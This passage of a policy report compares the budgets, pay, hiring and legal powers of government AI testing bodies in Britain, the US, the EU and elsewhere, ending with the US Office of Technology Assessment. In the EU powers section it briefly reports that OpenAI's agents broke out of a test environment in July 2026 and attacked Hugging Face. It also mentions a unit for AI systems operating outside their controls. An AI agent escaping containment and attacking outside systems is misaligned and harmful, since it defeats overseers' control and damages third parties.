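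The longer review, in June 2025, gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, the institute's share is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year that the institute reports. If the £240 million covered only the three years for which the review set day-to-day budgets, it would be £80 million a year. The four-year reading fits better because British accounts treat most research as capital spending, and the review set capital budgets for four years.

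On that reading, the settlement offered the institute security but no growth. In June 2025, officials also had to set a sum that would last until March 2030, almost five years later. They had to plan more than twice as far ahead as NIST's officials do, so a British figure has more time to become outdated.

The government raised the institute's funding 16 months after the review, during the first year of the settlement, rather than waiting until 2030. Other programs have had increases too, including £40.5 million added since the review for AI Exemplars, according to a science department memorandum on the UK Parliament website. A British settlement therefore works more like a starting amount, which ministers can raise or lower at the next Budget.

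### The extra £120 million

The Treasury announced the increase on October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as money for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget measures.

In its notice, the Treasury promises the institute £120 million but does not say over how many years. In the same notice, it promises £10 million "per year" to study how AI will change jobs, so the £120 million is probably a total for several years. It would be hard to spend in one year, because the institute would have to spend at almost three times its present rate, and half of the 2026–27 financial year had already passed when the Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget.

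The most likely period is the two or three years from April 2027 to the end of the current settlement. The table shows the effect of different periods, assuming the institute also keeps its £66 million a year. The dollar figures use a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

| Period of the £120 million | Added each year | Yearly total | In dollars | Multiple of the US center's $11.0 million | Multiple of its requested $28.0 million |
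|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £60 million | £126 million | $169 million | 15 | 6 |
| 3 years | £40 million | £106 million | $142 million | 13 | 5 |
| 4 years | £30 million | £96 million | $129 million | 12 | 5 |

Even if Congress grants the full American request, the US center will probably have a fifth or a sixth of the UK institute's budget. Without the British increase, the share would have been almost a third.

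### The comparison with the US center

The Associated Press was right that the US center gets about one-eighth as much as the UK institute. At $1.34 to the pound, the institute's £66 million is about $89 million, and the center's $11.0 million is 12.4 percent of that. This ratio uses the UK budget from before the October increase. If the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund is included, the ratio is closer to one-sixth.

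The gap is much wider in The Star, which compares £360 million (about $480 million) of British government backing with the roughly $10 million that the US center would receive this year. That is a ratio of 48 to 1, but the British figure is a total for several years and the American one is for a single year, so the ratio isn't very informative. The £360 million also equals the £240 million from the spending review plus the £120 million from the Budget. This may be a coincidence, because the article appeared in May, five months before the Treasury announced the increase.

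Neither budget includes everything its testers use. The UK institute lists its priority access to public supercomputers separately from its £66 million, and the US center borrows tests and expertise from its partners. Calculating an exact ratio between the two bodies' resources would require a common set of accounts, which the two governments don't publish. Still, no plausible correction would make their resources close to equal.

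### What several years of money allow

A department that knows its budget until 2029 or 2030 can make commitments that outlast the financial year. For example, the institute can offer a two-year research grant that starts in September and crosses two year-ends, and be reasonably confident of paying the last installment. The same goes for a long contract with a security firm. An American manager on ten weeks of stopgap funding would be more likely to offer a short contract.

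A credible multi-year budget matters to recruits too. Someone who leaves an AI company for government gives up a good deal of money, but at least doesn't have to fear that the job will disappear in the spring. The institute can also start building a new test in any month, without checking whether it counts as new work under a stopgap funding law.

Computing is a weaker example than it looks. Priority access to public machines spares the institute from buying its own supercomputer, but a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra runs on its developer's machines, so the institute needs only permission and a fairly small usage budget to test it. The public machines matter more for open-weight models, which testers have to host themselves, and for the institute's own research on safeguards and alignment.

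Under the settlement, the institute must still spend each year's money by March 31, and a sudden increase makes that harder. If the £120 million adds £40 million a year and a senior tester costs about £200,000 with pension and taxes, the increase would pay for about 200 more people, but the institute took about three years to recruit its first 100.

### Pay and hiring

The UK institute's researchers are civil servants, but normal civil service pay would be far too low for this work, so the institute adds an allowance. In its 2025 job advertisements, the highest of the ordinary technical levels paid £145,000, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. These jobs sit outside the pay framework that the government uses for its other digital and data specialists. The allowance did not need an act of Parliament, whereas the US House bill would use a statute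 to give the American center special pay for up to 15 people.

Yet £145,000 is only about $195,000, just under the $197,200 cap on most US federal salaries. The exemption is generous by British standards, and London's technology companies generally pay less than San Francisco's, but it does not put the institute ahead of its American counterpart on salary. According to The Star, many of the institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, who now chairs the institute, had to sell an early stake in Anthropic when he joined. The company's valuation later rose from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

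Hiring rules are also somewhat flexible. The law requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which polices that rule, allows exceptions for some appointments of up to two years, including secondments and temporary hires with specialist skills. A department can use these exceptions to bring in a researcher quickly and run a full competition later.

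In October 2023, a month before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute, the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, capped the size of the civil service. The institute still grew, partly because Sunak wanted it to and partly because a cap on total numbers, unlike Trump's freeze on vacant posts, lets ministers expand a unit they favor if others shrink.

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 full-time frontier AI researcher in the department |
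| May 2024 | More than 30 technical staff |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 employees |
| October 2026 | More than 100 technical experts |

The two staff counts are not strictly comparable. The May 2026 figure, from The Star, appears to cover all staff, while the latest, from Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), covers only technical experts. Both are also round numbers, so they can't show whether the institute grew over the summer.

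Pay probably takes up a minor part of the budget. If 100 people all earned £145,000 and pensions and taxes added 40 percent, they would cost about £20 million, less than a third of £66 million. Policy and operations staff may add to this, and computing, contractors and grants take much of the rest. If the institute had been short of money for salaries, it could presumably have moved some from those other lines. Hiring seems to be limited more by finding suitable people and getting them through security checks than by money.

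The institute will soon face new competition for engineers. The October package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI cyber defenses and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will respond to AI systems operating outside their controls. The institute's £120 million is about a quarter of the total. Several of these programs will need engineers who can build cyber ranges, and a new unit with an unspent budget might hire them from the institute.

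### A unit without a statute

From its launch until the summer of 2026, the institute was a directorate of the science department and had no separate legal status. On July 22, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the center, and divides the rest of the department's work among other ministries. On November 30, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still placed the institute in the science department.

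The breakup of the science department shows the limits of a protected multi-year budget. The Treasury had agreed the settlement with the department, which then promised £240 million to the institute, its own directorate. Thirteen months later the government announced the end of the department. Money normally follows a function when it moves, and Parliament approves the transfer in the Estimates, so the institute should not lose money in the move. But it now competes with different programs, under new ministers who can cut its budget as freely as the old ones could.

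Britain sometimes gives a research body firmer legal protection than the institute has. The research agency ARIA, which Pinsent Masons reports received at least £1 billion in the same spending review, has its own act of Parliament. Ministers could not fold ARIA into another department with little more than a press notice, as they could with the institute.

A young body benefits from being easy to reorganize. The institute had one or two researchers in mid-2023 and was testing unreleased models the following year. A bill to create it would have taken months of parliamentary time, and its duties would have been written before anyone had built a cyber range for AI agents. Being easy to reorganize would be a weakness only under a government that disliked the institute's findings, which Britain has not yet had.

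### The computing that Labour shelved in 2024

Britain's clearest case of promised money being withdrawn involved computers the institute expected to use. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects. About £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh University, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for AI work. The science department said the previous government had announced both projects without budgeting for them. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

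The episode resembles an American authorization, in that the Conservatives had announced a sum and researchers had planned around it, but it was never funded. A spending review is firmer because the Treasury allocates the funds to a department, but a minister's announcement between reviews can be as unfunded as some lines in the CHIPS and Science Act.

Labour restored most of the plan within a year. In January 2025 it promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and it funded the expansion in the June spending review. According to Pinsent Masons, it also pledged up to £750 million in that review for a supercomputer at Edinburgh, slightly less than the cost of the project it had cancelled ten months earlier.

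The institute's figure of more than £1.5 billion in computing covers both of those programs, so the cancellation removed much of the computing its researchers had been told to expect. The cancellation seems to have done little harm to testing. The institute's two joint reports with the US center came out that November and December, and neither test needed the unbuilt Edinburgh machine. It more likely hurt projects that require training or modifying large models, and researchers' trust in British promises.

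### The debate of autumn 2026

By October 2026 people in Westminster were asking whether an institute that can only request access to models was still enough. Few were complaining that it was short of money. Taylor (2026) asked in the headline of *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in a magazine for Parliament on October 23, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor thinks the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but is "treading a delicate path".

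The path is delicate because developers cooperate voluntarily. Companies might show the institute less if it became an enforcer, but while it remains a research body they can stop sharing at any time. Ten days before Taylor's article, a Commons committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of four large developers about their work with the institute, and finally the institute itself (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

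The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which followed on November 18, calls the institute's work "invaluable" and attributes it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The committee wants the government to protect both. It lists ten gaps in British AI policy, the second of which is the lack of legal powers to obtain models. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to stop a release. The list does not include a shortage of money for the institute, although the committee also wants Britain to keep funding and renewing its expertise.

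Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had argued for building expertise first. In his speech of October 12, he recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the people to enforce them. This is a good argument for funding the institute, but the comparison also supports the other side, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and the institute's staff have no such right to enter AI companies.

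The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on November 29. The next day he read out two passages before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. In the first passage, the directors warn that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, which appears to be speeding up development. In the second, they say that on the current course "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stress their uncertainty.

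Those passages are about the capacity of everyone who oversees AI, and they don't mention the institute's own staff or budget. A larger institute could build harder tests and cover more models, but that alone would not solve the problem they warn about, because the institute still could not make a company slow down during testing or reveal how it had trained a model.

Burnham's reply may still create more work for testers. One of his four principles was independent verification of how developers manage risks, possibly by experts placed inside the labs. He did not say who would supply these experts. If the institute kept six people at each of five leading companies, it would need 30, close to a third of its technical staff, and the extra £120 million would pay for less of its other work.

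### What explains the institute's output

The multi-year settlement explains little of what the institute has done so far, because it began only in April 2026. The institute published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the last year of an older spending review, and its report on Claude Opus 4.5 under a Labour budget that covered only one year. Sunak's 2023 promise of funding to the end of the decade may have given early recruits some confidence, but the condition attached to it made clear that a later government could withdraw it.

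The amount of money explains the institute's work better than the length of its settlements does. A body with $11.0 million could not easily have built the institute's hardest cyber range while still testing other models. The £100 million in 2023 also let the taskforce recruit from its first weeks. Money is less obviously connected with speed, since the US center, with an eighth of the budget, produced reports on two Chinese models within a week of their release.

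For testing unreleased models, access matters at least as much as funding. The UK institute got Anthropic's Mythos Preview when no other government body outside the United States did, and no budget could have bought that access. Developers also benefit. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The Star that companies "strengthen their system with us". Skilled staff therefore help the institute win access, which in turn attracts staff who want to work on the newest models.

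Much of this began in the Prime Minister's office. The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak gave the institute money, a summit for its launch and direct access to him. De Zoete had been one of his AI advisers. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser under both Keir Starmer and Burnham. A researcher considering a job at the institute could expect someone powerful to read the results. At the US center, by contrast, one director left after four days and another after three months in 2026.

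Money and political backing are hard to treat as rival causes, because the backing produced much of the money. But a government can seek more money for a testing body without consistently supporting its work. The Trump administration has requested two and a half times the center's current budget, but it has also halted reports and changed directors, which the larger sum would not have prevented. In Britain the backing came before the money and has so far survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. That backing probably explains more of the institute's record than any feature of the spending review.

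The arrangement depends heavily on a few people. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute had also been under an interim director that spring. But its staff published their results on GPT-6 Astra in the week she stepped back, and their results on the hardest cyber range two months later. The technical teams can evidently keep working through a change at the top. However, they have not had to work under a prime minister who wanted them to stop. Burnham told MPs that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for setting up "a global asset".

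## The EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific institutes

The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to a model, which the UK institute cannot, and it is funded through a seven-year budget plan. But fewer than 40 people work in its AI safety unit, and the office does not seem to have published an evaluation of any frontier model. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have smaller institutes, some of which also have multi-year funding.

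### Where the AI Office's money comes from

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. It opened in June 2024, halfway through the 2021–2027 budget plan, and draws its funding from two existing sources. The Commission's administrative budget pays the Office's permanent officials. The Digital Europe Programme, which spends about €8 billion over the seven years on computing, AI, cybersecurity and digital skills, pays for outside contracts and some of the other staff.

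Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, puts the office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million), using figures from the think tank Center for Future Generations. That is less than half of the £100 million the British taskforce started with. The period the EU figure covers is unclear. If it is the four years from 2024 to 2027, the funding comes to about €11.6 million ($14 million) a year, more than the US center's $11.0 million. The true cost must be higher. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, and at a full cost of perhaps €100,000 each, they would take €14.5 million a year, not counting spending on tests.

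Only about half of those people enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission lists six units, whose work includes robotics and innovation policy as well as safety. A fair comparison with the US center or the UK institute would count only the AI safety unit and perhaps some of the lawyers.

### Staff and contracts

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work the next month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 if they had all joined and nobody had left. On July 30, 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026) that it had 145, as reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous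 AI Tests Regulators*. The counts may be based on different definitions of staff, but the office has had trouble growing, since it was still near its opening size after two years.

The same official counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in AI safety. Other counts differ a little. Stan (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the two units together at 71. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that AI safety had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

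Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the gap with British pay is smaller than it looks, but the UK institute still pays much more at the top. The Commission's pay scales are rigid, and it has no equivalent of the British talent allowance. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

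It also has fewer people to choose from. Staff must be EU citizens, while the UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. There is also informal pressure in Brussels to balance hires among the 27 member states. Hiring takes months, and Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, in early August, some 20 months later, although the salary had presumably been available throughout.

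The AI Office has a seven-year budget, but its new jobs are guaranteed for only one year. In July 2026 the Commission invited people to express interest in about 40 jobs that it expected to fill during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers a first contract of one year, which can be extended to a maximum of six years in all, regardless of performance. The posts are for contract agents, a category that the European Commission (2026) uses for extra capacity in specialized fields with too few officials. Applicants need a second EU language and have to pass a standard test.

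The Commission also reserves the right to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment", depending on the 2027 budget and the plan for 2028 to 2034. A seven-year plan gives good security in its early years but very little in its last, because nobody knows what follows. Someone hired in the middle of 2027 who stayed the maximum six years would spend all but the first six months under the 2028 to 2034 plan, which governments had not yet agreed when the job was advertised.

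### What the new posts are for

The Commission had proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. The number probably comes from an estimate in slides that the Commission presented to national officials in December 2025, which are included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission estimates that it needs 53 more full-time posts for a new task and can fill 15 by moving existing staff, which leaves 38.

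The new task is supervising AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It covers chatbots and similar products, so much of the work will be about how companies use models and what they tell customers. The office already had the separate job of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The July call is partly for people who can build and run model evaluations, and the managers of the two units can divide the new staff as they like, but adding 38 posts is not the same as doubling the 38-person AI safety staff.

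The Commission also told the national officials that member states would together need 117 posts to do the same supervision themselves, so by that estimate 53 posts in Brussels would be cheaper. The Commission proposed to pay for the new posts from the part of the Digital Europe Programme's budget that covers its running costs.

The EU approved its 2027 budget on time. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on November 11, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). On November 25, more than a month before the year began, The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported that Parliament had given its final approval by 406 votes to 184. It is not yet clear whether the final budget includes all 38 posts.

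### Buying evaluations from outside

The office has tried to make up for its small staff by hiring outside testers. Its main purchase is a €9,080,000 tender for technical help, split into six lots. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the winners of the five risk lots are to run workshops with the office, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and build new tests that stay private to the Commission. Private tests are worth paying for because developers can't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

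The tender was public by May 2, 2025, when MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) appeared. This may have been an advance notice, since the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the search for contractors as still to come. Bids were due on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). On February 3, 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio (2026) announced that it was part of the group chosen for the CBRN lot.

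The first public news of this award came 277 days after the first report of the tender and 162 days after bidding closed. The contract's signing date does not seem to be public. It may be earlier than February 3, since winners often wait to announce, or later. During the 277 days, American developers released at least eight leading models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.2.

This delay came from writing requirements, waiting for bids and judging them, not from a late budget. The Digital Europe Programme, which funds the tender, already had its money for 2025, and the whole tender is about a tenth of 1 percent of the program's seven-year total. Some of the time was needed for fairness, because the Commission has to give every qualified bidder an equal chance, and that matters in a field where many evaluators also work for the companies they evaluate. An American or British official who needed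 a few months of help from a security firm could probably arrange a small contract much sooner.

The sums are also small once divided. The CBRN lot is worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that urged safety groups to bid. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the work as a three-year project. The consortium's six members are FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. An equal split would give each €100,000 a year, about enough for one specialist.

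The contract does show one advantage of European budgeting. The EU separates commitments, which are legal pledges to spend, from payments, so officials can make a pledge now and pay it over several years. A three-year contract from early 2026 can therefore run into 2029, past the end of the current plan, without a new funding decision, which gives the outside testers a firmer arrangement than the staff the Commission is hiring to supervise them.

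### The powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91 of the act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and require corrective measures under Article 93, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, about 13 times the AI Office's reported funding.

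The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Requesting documents is the natural first step for a team with more lawyers than spare testers, and the law also supports starting there. The office can order an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU. It must first consult a board of national representatives. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the office to a danger.

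Documents have limits, however. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices so that the office can compare companies. The comparison would be cheap and useful, but it would still depend on the companies' own accounts, so the office also needs people who can run a test.

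The timing of the powers is a bigger weakness. The act generally exempts a company's testing before it releases a model, according to a New York Times article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It was therefore unclear whether the EU's rules applied when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The exemption makes the AI Office's right of access most useful after millions of people already have the model, while the UK institute often gets models earlier by agreement.

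Voluntary cooperation could fill the gap. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading labs, though that could occupy most of the AI safety unit's staff.

### Money, posts and politics

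There is a good case that the office is too small. The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had held back enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which belongs to the winning CBRN group, told Soares that because only about 35 people work on enforcement, the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two enforcement units.

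But reaching Voss's figure of 200 people would cost little by EU standards. Adding 128 people to the current 72 would cost about €12.8 million a year at €100,000 each. The EU's 2027 budget provides €211.5 billion in payments, and €12.8 million is about 4 percent of the €300 million that Parliament's negotiators added to the Commission's proposal in the autumn. A shortage of money in the EU as a whole cannot explain the staffing gap.

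The Commission's main constraint is permission to hire. The annual budget caps its number of permanent posts, and governments have pressed for years to keep that number down. A well-funded spending program can't use its money to hire officials, and it can pay for contract agents only from the small part reserved for running costs. The cap resembles the American hiring freeze but is milder and lasts longer.

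If the Commission had given the office another €10 million in January 2025, the office could have launched a second tender or advertised for more staff. At the pace of the first tender, a second would have produced a contract around the end of the year. The new jobs would have had the same pay scales and nationality rule as the existing ones, which the office was already struggling to fill. Perhaps some of the money would have reached testers by mid-2026. Higher pay for 20 specialists and a faster way to buy small studies would probably have done more, and both would have cost less than €10 million.

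Politics has slowed the office too. Officials in Brussels worry that strict rules will hurt European companies, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had not decided by late September whether to regulate more. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If the Commission fears retaliation, it may be slow to open a case, whatever its staff have found. Voss, who belongs to von der Leyen's party, blamed the Commission's working methods and said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. It is hard to say how much of the caution is due to politics and how much to a small staff, since an office with 38 testers has good reason to avoid a dispute with a company that employs thousands.

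### The plan for 2028 to 2034

The Commission's proposed 2028-2034 budget would raise digital spending substantially, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 Budget Proposal Includes Substantial Increase for Cyber, Digital Programmes*. The Digital Europe Programme would become part of a larger European Competitiveness Fund. The proposal also seeks 2,500 more staff for the EU's authorities. heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU* reports that the Commission cited a particular shortage of experts in IT security and AI, after an earlier staff cut of 5 percent.

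The extra staff would help the AI Office more than the extra spending would. But many departments will want some of those 2,500 posts, and every member state has to agree to the plan. The countries that pay the most into the EU budget usually try to cut administrative costs first. A bigger fund could also make the office's position more difficult, because money for testing would come from a program meant mainly to help European industry.

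If the plan still covers seven years, officials will have to guess in 2027 what testing will cost in 2034. A flexible plan with a modest sum for testing would probably be better than a fixed amount for each year.

### Canada

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. (Its initials, CAISI, are the same as the US center's old ones.) The institute is part of the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but two other organizations do much of its work. CIFAR, a research organization, gives grants to academics, and the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects for the government.

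This is a sensible design for a country with excellent AI researchers and few frontier developers. A professor can plan a three-year project and hire a doctoral student for it. But grants are a slow way to test a newly released model, and academics usually have no access to unreleased ones. The institute does not seem to have published its own test of a newly released frontier model, but it has tested models jointly with other governments, most visibly in a July 2025 exercise on AI agents.

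That exercise also involved Australia, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The participants gave agents ordinary tasks in several languages and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. They also ran cybersecurity tests. The aim was to learn how to test agents consistently, so the organizers put little weight on which model did best. Such work helps later evaluations but can't identify the risks of a particular release.

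### Australia

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million. The institute opened in early 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australian budgets normally set out new spending over four years, which would make the funding about A$7.5 million a year.

Australian officials took part in the July 2025 exercise before Australia had an institute or a budget for one. A government can evidently do some testing by borrowing staff from other work. Doing so for a dozen or more frontier launches a year would be much harder. It is too early to tell from the institute's record whether a four-year budget helps.

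### Japan and South Korea

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency works to a five-year plan ending in March 2028, but receives its government grant yearly. The institute's own budget is hard to estimate because about a dozen ministries and agencies contribute to its work. The institute published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming in September 2024.

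The Japanese institute had about 30 staff in late 2025. The government then said it would double that number and eventually aim for around 200, with Britain as its model. The yearly grant did not prevent that decision, but it may well affect how long the growth takes.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory, and planned to expand it to about 30 staff. The country's AI law, in force since January 22, 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which neither the US center nor the UK institute has. Its money still passes through the yearly budget and its host, but the host can lend it engineers, computers and an accounts department, which a new agency would need a year or two to assemble.

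### Singapore

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, opened in 2022 with S$50 million from two government agencies and became the national AI safety institute in May 2024. The money appears to cover about five years, or about S$10 million a year. It also pays for research on privacy and other matters, so only part of it goes to AI testing.

Singapore has been unusually active for its size. Singapore, Britain and the United States led a first joint test in November 2024, on a model that Meta had already released, and Singapore helped lead the exercise on agents the next year. In February 2025, its media and technology regulator published results from a contest in which people from nine Asian countries probed four models for cultural bias. These tests cover languages and cultures that American testers tend to neglect. The tests needed no early access, so the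 organizers could choose their own dates.

### Length of funding and amount of testing

The table converts the sums at rough rates of $1.18 to the euro, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar, $0.67 to the Australian dollar and $0.78 to the Singapore dollar.

| Institute | Sum | Length of commitment | Dollars a year | Staff | A dated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Unclear; 4 years if it covers 2024 to 2027 | About $14 million | 145, with 38 in AI safety | Requests to developers, August 24, 2026 |
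| Canada | C$50 million | 5 years | About $7 million | Unclear | Joint test of agents, July 2025 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Probably 4 years | About $5 million | Unclear | Joint test of agents, July 2025 (before the institute opened) |
| Singapore | S$50 million | Probably 5 years, from 2022 | About $8 million | Unclear | Joint test of agents, July 2025 |
| Japan | No clear separate sum | Yearly grant to a host with a 5-year plan | Unclear | About 30 in late 2025 | Red teaming guide, September 2024 |
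| South Korea | No clear separate sum | Yearly | Unclear | About 30 planned | Joint test of agents, July 2025 |

The bodies with four or five years of money do not appear to test new models more promptly than the US center, which suggests that annual funding is not the main obstacle to timely testing. Canada has roughly two-thirds of the center's yearly budget and a much longer commitment, yet the center, not Canada, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro within a week of its release. Canada could have downloaded the same open-weight model on the same day. It had chosen to spend much of its money on research grants, which a longer commitment would only have extended.

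The comparison is rough because there are only a few institutes, they differ in almost everything, and some may have tested models without telling the public. Small countries may also publish little testing because they choose to leave the first test of an American model to the Americans and the British and concentrate on their own languages, which is a reasonable and perhaps good choice.

That defense doesn't work for the EU, which has a larger population than the United States and a law that depends on judging frontier models. The AI Office's lack of powers before August 2026 held it back, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the UK institute tested unreleased models with no powers at all. Britain could hire well-known researchers quickly at special pay rates, and developers wanted their help. The AI Office had lower pay, a narrower pool of candidates and a nine-month tender. Developers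 that showed it unfinished models would also have been giving evidence to their future regulator. A team that developers were eager to work with might have overcome that problem, but the office was still advertising for much of that team in the summer its powers began.

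## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

No AI testing body has yet lost its whole budget, but an older expert body has. In 1995, Congress withdrew all funding from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and closed it. The office studied new technologies for members of Congress, in fields from energy to medicine. Although it had a founding law, a bipartisan board and supporters in both parties, it closed less than 11 months after an election.

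Congress created the office with the Technology Assessment Act of October 1972. Members often had to vote on expensive technical projects the president proposed, and they got much of their information from the agencies that wanted to run those projects. Representative Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Skeptics replied that the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), both of which already worked for Congress, could do the job for less, an argument that later skeptics repeated in 1995.

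### Size and design

The office's first appropriation, for fiscal 1974, was $2 million. Its last full-year appropriation, for fiscal 1995, was $21.3 million, after Congress canceled $0.7 million of the original $22 million. That is roughly $40 million in today's money, more than three times the US center's budget. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) puts the budget at $35 million in 1992, its highest point, but that figure is in 2019 dollars.

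Congress also capped the office's staff at 143 from fiscal 1985 onward. Some sources give about 200 for the early 1990s, probably because the office began counting contractors. Many of the permanent staff were scientists. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the office's board, told colleagues in 1995 that 58 percent had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at GAO.

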